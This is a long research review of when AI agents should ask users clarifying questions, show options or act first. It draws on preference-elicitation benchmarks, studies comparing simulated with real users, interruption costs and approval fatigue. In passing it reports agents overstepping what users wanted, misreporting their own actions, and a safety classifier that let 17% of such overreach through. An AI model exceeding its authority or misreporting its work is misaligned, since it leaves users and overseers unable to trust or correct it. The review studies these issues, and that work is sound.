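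Although the agents' instructions described the three kinds of feature and what each one requires, the median number of explanations was zero for all five models tested. GPT-5.2 used one in five of its questions to confirm something the user had already said clearly, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. The agents did show items, but often described them only by the features the user had already mentioned, which couldn't teach her anything new. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about a suitable item and the agent repeated the same features.

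Saracay and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b. In one, they replaced the agents' descriptions of items with ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%, and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 19% to 30%. This is good evidence that how an agent presents options affects its success rate, at least with these users.

In the other, they gave the agents the user's purchase history. They report no significant benefit, and success rates were lower with the history for both models in all three domains. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 24% with it and 36% without it. Users also formed fewer preferences in these conversations, perhaps because the agents relied on the records and explored less.

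### Which preferences count as unformed in CoShop

Nobody asked the real customers which questions they could have answered. Saracay and colleagues inferred it from purchases with a formula:

s = log₂(p_catalogue / p_user)

Here p_catalogue is the share of items in the catalogue that have the same value as the target, and p_user is the share of the user's past purchases that do. If s is below −1, the user has bought items with that value at more than twice the rate expected from their share of the catalogue, and the feature counts as a search feature. If s is from −1 up to 1, it is an experience feature. If s is 1 or above, or the user has never bought an item with that value, it is a credence feature.

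Suppose the target is a V-neck sweater and 10% of the items in the catalogue have V-necks. If 40% of the user's past purchases had V-necks, s is −2 and she can answer a question about necklines. If only 10% of them did, s is 0 and she has to see examples first.

The formula has odd consequences. If more than half the catalogue shares a value, no user can have bought that value at more than twice its catalogue rate, so it can never make a feature count as a search feature. Most clothes have no sequins, and the formula classes sequins as an experience feature for all 100 clothes shoppers, which implies that none of them can answer the question "Do you want sequins?" It classes the author's name as a credence feature for all 100 readers, which implies that they need an explanation before they can say which author they like. Price is the standard example of a search feature, but the formula classes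 it as one for only 14 of the clothes shoppers.

By this formula, an average user needs an example or an explanation for 83% of the features that matter in clothes, 90% in films and 91% in books. The sweater study does not support shares that high. GPT-5.2's fall from 57.0% to 27.7% therefore shows how much performance would drop if nearly all preferences were unformed.

The formula also partly explains why purchase history didn't help. A feature counts as an experience feature when past purchases reveal no clear taste, so the history is uninformative about it. A feature often counts as a credence feature when the user has mostly bought something else, and in that case the history is misleading. An agent could still learn something from the records of real customers whose unformed preferences follow from their habits, as the Hamburg traveller's might.

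The scoring also works against agents in two ways. The simulated user counts an explanation only if it spends at least a paragraph on a single feature, but the agents were instructed to keep messages short and to explain features "briefly". An agent that explained lyocell well in two sentences got no credit, so the median of zero may understate how much agents explained. The program that reads the agents' questions also ignored some valid ones. When it classified a question as concerning no feature in the catalogue, human readers agreed only 59% of the time.

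### The age of the models

The models in *ACCORD* date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest in CoShop are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests 54 models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but on the related problem of inferring implicit preferences from records of 42 real people's daily lives. There appear to be no published results on *ACCORD* or CoShop for models this recent.

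Newer models would probably score higher, but better searching alone would add little, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always found the target when it knew what to look for. To improve much, newer models would have to describe and explain more. PersonaCUABench gives some reason to doubt that they would, since few of GPT-6 Astra's questions in that benchmark were about requirements that users had omitted.

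### How far simulated users resemble people

In both benchmarks, a language model plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

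The simulators made the work easier by cooperating too much. A simulated customer tends to give her full name, email address and order number at once, while a real one may write only that she needs help with a return under "Sarah". Real customers wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and complained more openly when something went wrong. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, that simulator became less lifelike overall.

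Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On moderately difficult tasks, where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this is probably chance, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed occasionally, and there were only three tasks at each difficulty level.

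The causes of failure also differed. The agent was to blame in 49% of failed conversations with simulated users, and the user in 40%. In failed conversations with people, the agent was to blame in 24% and the user in 62%, often because of a misunderstanding or because the person did only part of what the task required. A developer who looked only at the simulated failures would focus too much on the agent's execution and too little on helping users express themselves.

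The choice of simulator can also change the results. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test of long coding sessions, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7% with one simulator and lost to it by 24.0% to 30.7% with another. *ACCORD* and CoShop each used a single simulator, so small differences between their agents are weak evidence that one agent is better. The gap between 0.8 and 0.2 in *ACCORD*'s shopping scores is too large for the choice of simulator to explain.

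These findings don't show whether the two benchmarks are too easy or too hard. Ordinary simulated users volunteer too much. They also accept most recommendations, while real users reject nearly half, according to earlier work cited in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026). The simulated users in *ACCORD* and CoShop follow rules that stop them from volunteering too much, but the rules may make them hold back more than real users do. A real shopper can imagine sequins without seeing any, and may mention her luggage while talking about something else.

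A hidden target is also a poor measure of whether a person is satisfied. Zhou and colleagues found that people disagreed with the benchmark on 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures, judging them successful. They also judged a third of its successes to be failures or only partly successful. CoShop counts every item except the target as a failure, although a real shopper might be just as happy with another sweater.

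The people in both comparisons followed scripts that specified what they wanted, so simulators differed from people even when both had the user's wishes in writing. Neither study tested people who were still working out what they wanted, and simulators may resemble those people even less.

### People with preferences of their own

Some studies let people follow their own preferences. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants read eight scenarios in which a system recommends products and chose the reply they would like to receive. Early in a conversation, they mostly chose questions about features over examples of items, although no single approach suited every situation. This result supports asking first, but the study measured what people like to be asked, not how good their answers are. The sweater shoppers might also have chosen a question about necklines and then been unable to answer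 it.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people's words predict their choices. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 more choices, and any choice, theirs or the agent's, could determine their bonus. An agent given only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones correctly, compared with 71% for an agent given only the written instructions. Two past choices were enough for an agent to match the accuracy it achieved with the instructions.

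The difference is small, and it probably arises because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the choices themselves, so the preferences could be expressed in words. This suggests a third possibility besides unsaid and unformed preferences, in which a person has a preference and acts on it but describes it badly. Their answer to a question would then mislead the agent.

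The study can't show how common unformed preferences are, because participants had already made 13 choices, which in effect served as examples they could look at while they wrote. Participants also couldn't tell which method suited them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, they picked the better one no more often than chance. An agent therefore shouldn't rely on users to say whether they would rather answer questions or see options.

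### An experiment that would settle the matter

An experiment to measure how common unformed preferences are would need people who are making a real choice, a way to check their answers, and a comparison group that gets no help. It could work like this:

1. Recruit people who are about to buy something, such as a jacket, and let them buy what they choose.
2. Ask each person about ten features. For each feature, randomly give her an open question, a question that names a specific value, a set of examples, a short explanation, or the same open question twice.
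3. Let her look through the whole catalogue with full descriptions and choose, as the students in the FlatFinder study did with 100 housing offers.
4. Check how often her stated preference matches the item she chose.

Asking the same question twice shows how many people would have found an answer just by thinking again, which the sweater study couldn't measure. Asking a question that names a value is a direct test of the point on which *ACCORD* and CoPref disagree.

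Let m_q be the share of answers to open questions that match the final choice, m_e the share that match after examples, and m₀ the share that the agent would get right by guessing what most people want. Suppose that answers about unformed preferences are no better than this guess, and that examples are enough to form a preference. If u is the share of preferences that are unformed, then

m_q = (1 − u) · m_e + u · m₀

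and therefore

u = (m_e − m_q) / (m_e − m₀)

For example, if open questions matched 70% of final choices, examples matched 85% and guesses matched 40%, a third of the preferences would be unformed (u ≈ 33%). In the worked example with expensive mistakes, an agent that can't tell which preferences are unformed should show options once u is above about 24%. The experiment would only have to show whether u is above or below 24%, and the result may differ between a jacket and a flight.

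Examples could inflate m_e by shaping what people want. The researchers could check for this by varying the examples at random and seeing whether people's final choices follow the ones they were shown.

The experiment needn't be large. To tell a match rate of 80% from one of 70%, researchers would need about 290 answers for each of the five treatments, or roughly 150 people answering about ten features each. They would need somewhat more people because answers from the same person tend to be alike. For comparison, Ellis and Huang's study had 267 participants.

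The researchers could also give each participant a simulated twin. *PRISM-X* (2026) did this in a study of personalized models by giving a language model each participant's profile and having it talk to the same assistants. One set of twins could follow *ACCORD*'s rule and another CoPref's. The set that better predicted which questions people could answer would be the better one for future benchmarks, and the measured value of u could replace CoShop's formula.

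## What questions cost the people who answer them

In the worked example where corrections are expensive, a question about the airport is worth asking only if it costs the Hamburg traveller less than 9 francs. That cost includes the time she spends reading and answering. The question may also interrupt her other work, and the agent may stand idle until she replies. If she gets many questions, she may start answering without thinking. Researchers have measured the answering time fairly well, but the other effects much less well.

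### Reading and answering

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) counted how many questions people answer before they stop. Each participant read the description of a randomly assigned Amazon product, then had to find it from memory by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about its features. After every answer, the system displayed the 16 products it ranked highest. Participants could stop whenever they liked.

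For 53 participants, the system silently replaced wrong answers with right ones before choosing its next question. For another 48, it used their answers as given.

| | Wrong answers replaced | Answers used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product (mean) | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product (median) | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
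| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Median time per answer | 5.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

People will apparently tolerate a dozen questions if their answers help them make progress. When their own mistakes misdirected the system, they answered almost twice as many and were much more likely to quit because they were tired. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) found a similar tolerance in an earlier experiment, where participants answered an average of 15 questions per product and 71% said they would answer between 10 and 20.

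A user of an agent would probably accept fewer questions than the shoppers in the 2020 study did, because someone who delegates a booking wants to stop thinking about it. The shoppers were paid, had no task other than answering questions, and could see the list change after each reply.

Still, answering itself takes very little time. The average answer in the study took about seven seconds, which would cost the traveller 12 centimes if she values her time at 60 francs an hour. A question would have to take nine minutes to cost her 9 francs. Weighing a fare against a connection time takes longer than saying yes or no, but less than nine minutes.

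In *Is That Clear?*, participants answered two questions before each recommendation, and only 17% agreed that this took extra effort. They were slightly more satisfied with the assistant than people who got no questions (5.3 compared with 4.9 out of 7). Afterwards, they asked for a different option because of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for the group without questions, so the questions seem to have replaced some later corrections.

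*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good clarifying questions improved people's performance and satisfaction in web search, while poor and even mediocre ones did harm. People may do better with no questions than with poor or mediocre ones. *Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues) gives "What song information are you looking for?" as an example of a poor question. According to *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), search questions that came with three to five suggested answers were more useful than those with two.

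### Interruptions and waiting

A question that takes seven seconds to answer can set the user back several minutes if it arrives while they are concentrating on something else. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that research on interruptions treats the time people need to get back into a task as the main drawback of leaving it. Interruptions are least disruptive at natural breakpoints in the work. Agents make interruptions harder to manage because they may finish, stall or need an answer at any moment, so a user who turns to other work has to monitor both the agent and that work.

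Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. The participants couldn't predict how long a job would take, and one said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Ten often watched the agent to catch wrong assumptions, but this tended to feel like wasted time.

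This is a reason to ask before the work starts, while the user is still looking at the screen. If the agent asks two minutes later, it either interrupts her or waits for an answer without her knowing. But some questions arise only during the work, and an agent can handle some of them without stopping. The researchers built a side panel that lists the decisions an agent is making as it works, and tried it with 16 people. Participants said they felt less distracted, and they spotted choices they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to relate the panel's suggestions to the main task.

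People who have dealt with an agent's wrong guesses seem more willing to let it pause and check with them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Overall, 57% wanted the agent to stop and check with them when instructions were ambiguous. The share was 66% among those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, and 40% among the rest.

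An agent that never asks still leaves its user the work of checking what it did. Although 83% of the developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. They most often named reviewing code they hadn't written and tracking changes across files, sessions or agents.

### What users of Claude Code do

The largest dataset on real interruptions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The table gives the most common reasons.

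| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
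| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude's most common reason for stopping was therefore closer to showing options than to asking an open question.

The 5% in the last row may understate how often users discover new preferences, because it covers only interruptions, which are possible only while the agent is working. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most users can wait, read the result and type a new message, which doesn't count as an interruption. The Hamburg traveller, for example, objects to the 40-minute connection when she reads the itinerary, after the agent has finished. Some of the 32% who supplied context or corrections may also have been stating a preference for the first time.

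*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Many of these complaints must concern plain errors, so the 46% doesn't measure how often users discover new preferences. Some probably do involve new preferences, since *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went.

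The two datasets differ on whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Their volunteers may not be typical, and the two teams may have counted questions differently.

In Anthropic's data, people with about ten sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. The share of sessions in which users let Claude run with no approvals at all also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but Claude Code requires approvals by default, so part of the rise in sessions without approvals may just be people finding the setting that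 turns them off. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more intervention.

If routine approvals annoy people, an agent could save its questions for actions it can't undo. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). An agent that asked only before such actions would ask roughly once every 125 actions. But almost half the sample was software engineering, where undoing a change is unusually easy, so an agent that books travel would have to ask more often.

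### Answers that become routine

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them. The company calls this *approval fatigue*.

A careful user would grant nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. The developers' own accounts are better evidence of carelessness. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, and 21% said they did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often did so for at least one type of action.

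Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

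Requests for approval encourage this habit because the answer is almost always yes. "Shall I book the flight through Munich?" has the same weakness, while "Frankfurt or Munich?" at least requires a choice. Some evidence suggests that people don't tire of real questions so quickly. In the 2020 shopping study, the rate of wrong answers stayed roughly level throughout each conversation.

However, that rate was high from the start. Participants contradicted the product description in 12% of their answers in one version of the experiment and 17% in the other. They took about as long over wrong answers as right ones, so an agent couldn't have used response time to spot the mistakes. A few questions accounted for most of the errors, which suggests that their wording caused more errors than fatigue did.

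Wrong answers could matter far more than the seconds spent giving them. In the worked example, asking is better only if fewer than about 7% of answers would spoil a good guess. People surely know their dislike of an airport better than the details of a product they have just read about. But if close to 12% of their answers spoiled a good guess, the agent would do better to show options instead of asking.

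People can also check a result less carefully after answering questions. In *Is That Clear?*, participants spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation after questions, compared with 81 seconds without them, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They accepted 52% of faulty recommendations unchanged after questions, compared with 39% without them. The difference in how many errors they noticed was small enough to be chance.

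The effect was strongest for errors related to topics that participants had discussed with the assistant. For instance, after asking whether a participant wanted to install a smart lock herself, the assistant could recommend one that fit her answer but would arrive a week after her deadline. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with an error on a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. An agent that has just asked about airports should therefore check the rest of the flight details especially carefully, because the user may not check them.

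To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic has a model judge risky actions in place of the user. The system prompts the user only after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. On real work by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company calls the system clearly better than granting every permission in advance, and arguably worse than careful human approval.

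### Telling the agent that the user is busy

*LHAW*, the benchmark that removes information from long tasks, lists interruption, delay and lost trust as drawbacks of asking questions. It tested whether an agent adjusts to these drawbacks by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about a simulated user. It then measured how much further the model got through its tasks when it could ask questions than when it couldn't.

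| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in progress (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The agent asked the busy user less than half as many questions as it asked the waiting user, and kept about two-thirds of the benefit. The table also shows that extra questions quickly became less useful. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question. The next 80 added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each.

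The agent was also somewhat selective about when to ask. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 when it could work out the missing information and the user was busy. Telling the agent "I'm in meetings until four" may therefore be an easy way for the traveller to get fewer questions, though she would have to accept more guesses. Nobody in the experiment was really busy, so it shows how an agent responds when told that a user is busy but doesn't measure how much questions burden busy people.

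### Several agents sharing one person

So far, answering a question has taken time only from the user's own work. If she runs several agents at once, answering one agent's question also takes time from answering the others'. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the October 2026 paper behind the earlier rule for searching, models this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which may be in the user's records. In each period, the agent can search for it or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the user a question and keep searching or working until she replies. She is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

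The model charges for every period of delay, every search, every question sent and every answer given. It might seem that an agent with other work to do should put off asking, since it can keep busy. The opposite can be true. Suppose an agent needs to know the highest fare the traveller's employer will pay. There is a 50% chance that one search of her email will find it, and a 50% chance in each period that she is free to answer. A search costs 0.1, while a period of delay, sending a question and answering it each cost 1. The expected total costs are:

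| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has nothing else to do | **3.10** | 3.30 |
| The agent has one period of other work | 3.60 | **3.55** |

An agent with nothing else to do loses no working time by searching, and a successful search saves the traveller a question. If the agent still has fares to compare, searching delays that work, whereas it can keep comparing fares while it waits for her answer. It should therefore ask at once, and search only if she turns out to be unavailable. Her chance of having to answer then rises from 50% to 75%. The advantage of asking first is tiny here, but the example shows that an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily wasting its user's attention.

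The user also has to decide which waiting question to answer first. The paper proves that no method is always right if it scores each question on its own urgency and its agent's chance of finding the answer alone, then picks the highest score. In an example adapted from the paper, the traveller has one agent booking flights and another booking a hotel, and she can answer one question every period. Delaying the flights costs 4 per period, and the flight agent has a 75% chance of finding its answer by searching. Delaying the hotel costs 1 per period, and the hotel agent has a 10% chance.

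With only the flight and hotel agents, the user should answer the flight question first, for an expected cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. Suppose she adds an agent to book a restaurant. That agent can't find its answer in any records, and its delay costs 0.5. She should then answer the hotel question first, for a cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65, because the flight agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which frees her to deal with the restaurant next. A score calculated for each task separately would put the flight and hotel questions in the same order in both cases, since neither task has changed, so it would be wrong in one of them.

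The paper's solution is to calculate how much each pair of tasks costs by having to share one person:

Δ(i, j) = V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j)

V(i, j) is the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j when they share one person, and V(i) and V(j) are their costs if each has its own person. Suppose two agents can only wait for the same person, who is free half the time, and their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so Δ, the extra cost of sharing, is 2. A central program adds up these extra costs for all pairs and chooses the actions with the lowest estimated total cost.

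In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. Most of that saving comes from weighing searching against asking sensibly, since agents that did this but ignored one another did only about 1% worse than the full method. Coordination matters more as the number of agents grows, and it saved 12% with 48 tasks.

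The researchers also had language-model agents make sets of four purchases. When searches were expensive, coordination saved an average of 11% if the person was available a quarter of the time, although the results varied widely. It saved nothing if the person was always available.

These savings depend on values that the researchers chose, including one for the burden of interrupting someone. The model also assumes that people always answer correctly, however many questions they get, and that an agent never acts on a guess. It can therefore help a user with many agents decide which question to answer, but it can't help her decide whether an agent should have acted first and let her correct the result.

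## What a wrong result costs and whether the user notices it

Acting first pays off only if the user notices mistakes and can put them right cheaply. When corrections were cheap, acting first was the best course in the worked example, but only on the assumption that the Hamburg traveller notices 90% of the agent's errors. If she notices only a share d of them, acting first costs

0.3 × [10d + 100(1 − d)] = 30 − 27d

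Acting first therefore beats asking about the airport, which costs 7, only if d is above about 85%, and beats showing options, which costs 12, only if d is above about 67%. If she can also correct the booking after answering a question, acting first beats asking only if d is above about 95%.

### How often people notice errors

Real users may notice far fewer than 85% of errors. In *Is That Clear?*, participants said they noticed only half of the errors in responses that came without clarifying questions. If d is 0.5, acting first costs 16.5, more than twice as much as asking about the airport.

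But those participants were reading recommendations they hadn't yet accepted, so the low rate is also evidence against showing options. If the traveller recognizes only half of the problems in the itineraries she sees, showing them costs 21. The agent should still ask about the airport. Asking about the connection time costs 28, and acting first becomes the lowest-cost choice there, as long as the action stays easy to undo.

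People can miss errors even when they check for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it. In a smaller earlier study, 12 users accepted plausible work without examining it thoroughly and realized this only in retrospect. Telling users to check more carefully may therefore do little good unless they know what to check.

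One remedy is for the agent to list its assumptions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. That is discouraging, but it may not apply to preferences, because the tasks involved answering factual questions. A traveller who reads "I assumed 70 minutes is enough to change planes" only has to consult her own wishes, which may be easier than spotting a wrong fact.

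Complaints from users probably make errors look easier to notice than they are. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of agents that departed from the task, wasted resources, exceeded their authority, misreported their own actions or behaved rudely. In a follow-up study, people who had experienced a failure rated it more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but people can report only the failures they noticed, so their ratings leave out those they missed.

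Whether the user notices a wrong result also depends on the preference. The traveller will recognize the airport she dislikes when she reads its name, and she can judge the 40-minute connection if she looks at the times. If the agent has bought two separate tickets, she may see nothing wrong until the first plane is late, when the mistake is expensive to fix. CoShop's simulated users similarly failed to pick the right item when they lacked the preferences that distinguished it from the others. Acting first is therefore riskiest for credence features, which the user can't judge without an explanation.

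### How much late information helps

An error usually costs more to repair the later the user notices it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how this affects agents by supplying missing information partway through a task. It distinguishes four kinds of information:

- **Goal:** what the agent should produce, such as a CSV file.
- **Input:** which data to use or where to find them.
- **Constraint:** rules or thresholds, such as a date range.
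- **Context:** background knowledge about the subject.

The study's categories differ from the everyday sense of a forgotten constraint. A user who wants a CSV file will reject a file in another format, but the study counts the format as part of the goal. Its results for goals are therefore also relevant to conditions that users forget to state.

The researchers took 84 task variants from the LHAW benchmark, of which 36 involved tool use, 30 office work and 18 coding. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three groups, and DeepSeek V3.2 only on tool use. Agents got either full instructions or instructions with information missing. In some runs with incomplete instructions, a message supplied the missing information 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The researchers based these points on how many actions the same model took with full instructions. The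 message read like an afterthought from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." Agents couldn't ask for the missing information.

Each agent had three attempts under each condition. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded.

| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
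| Tool use: input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Tool use: constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Coding: goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Coding: constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Coding: input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal at the 10% mark did almost as well as those that knew it from the start. By the 70% mark, learning it no longer helped. In one task, agents exported data for a spreadsheet, and without further guidance they all chose JSON. At the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions to switch to CSV. By the 90% mark, all of them had finished in the wrong format.

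Late information still helped on coding tasks, where agents that learned a constraint 90% of the way through succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it. An agent can often fix a program by editing part of it, whereas the tool-use tasks were short and typically had one correct approach, so a wrong start wasted most of the work.

According to the paper's abstract, agents that receive information after the halfway point do worse than if they had never asked. The coding results in the table contradict this. On tool-use tasks, agents did score lower when they learned about the input at the 90% mark (0.25) than when they never learned about it (0.33), but the difference is too small to support a general rule.

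The samples are small. The fall from 0.78 to 0.39 means that agents succeeded in 7 of 18 combinations of task and model instead of 14. For coding constraints, the fall from 0.81 to 0.68 means that they succeeded in 21 of 31 combinations instead of 25. The constraint test on tool-use tasks provides no evidence about timing, because agents did no better with full instructions than without the constraint. The office tasks add little evidence, because agents failed every constraint task there under all conditions. The evidence on context covers only 5 combinations for tool use and 12 for coding.

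### Commitment and hidden constraints

The researchers explain the loss of value by *commitment*, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. They propose the bound

V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

where V(t) is the value of learning the information at point t, V(0) is its value at the start, and C(t) is the commitment by then. On tool-use tasks, knowing the goal from the start raised success by 0.40. If three quarters of the actions at the 30% mark depended on the goal, learning it then could add at most 0.10, which happens to be the improvement in the table. The researchers didn't measure C, so this only illustrates the bound.

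For a booking, counting actions can be misleading. Suppose an agent makes 20 searches and one non-refundable payment, and only the payment depends on the connection time. The user can't get the money back, but C is only about 5%, which suggests that a correction could still recover most of the value. Fewer than one in a hundred actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, so a simple count can hide the few that matter most. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo committed actions, so an agent with a good undo can do better than the bound predicts.

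Sometimes, as in AM-BENCH, nothing in the work reveals a constraint until the agent breaks it. By the time the agent learns of the constraint, the work may already conflict with it. Reconciling the two may then do more harm than the information does good, so the information's real value can be negative, not just below the bound.

In one office task, the user wanted a budget report with all figures in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to rescale the figures they already had, and sometimes introduced rounding errors or inconsistent formatting. They scored lower than agents that were never told about the requirement. But the benchmark results didn't confirm this as a general pattern, and on coding tasks late constraints helped.

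The researchers recommend supplying constraints before the work begins. If a traveller has not yet formed a preference, such as one about connection time, the closest the agent can come to this is to show them a draft itinerary early.

When agents decided for themselves whether to ask the user a question, they often asked late or not at all. In 300 separate office-task sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three. But an agent that asks about the goal halfway through a task may burden the user with a question whose answer has already lost most of its value.

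### Following corrections over many turns

A correction helps only if the agent follows it, and language models often do worse when they receive information in pieces. Laban and colleagues (2025) compared models given complete instructions in one message with models given the information over several turns. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that performance in that study was about 30% lower over several turns. *SeDT* (2026), citing the same study, notes that models pay too little attention to constraints in the middle of a conversation.

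*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reported that even frontier models still had this problem in May 2026, but showed that training can greatly reduce it. The same model served as both teacher and student. The teacher saw the whole task at once, while the student saw it in pieces and learned to respond as the teacher did. Small models trained this way reached 92% to 100% of the performance they had with complete instructions.

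These experiments don't quite test correction because, as *Intent Mismatch* points out, Laban and colleagues' simulated users didn't object when the model made a wrong assumption. A real user who writes "not through Frankfurt" gives the model a clearer signal. The experiments are at least as relevant to clarifying questions as to corrections, because the answers to those questions also arrive after the original request.

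Let k be the chance that the agent follows what the user tells it later. When a correction is cheap, the expected losses in the worked example become:

| Course | Expected loss | If k = 1 | If k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about an unsaid preference | 34 − 27k | 7 | 15.1 |
| Show options | 36 − 24k | 12 | 19.2 |
| Act, then correct | 32.7 − 27k | 5.7 | 13.8 |

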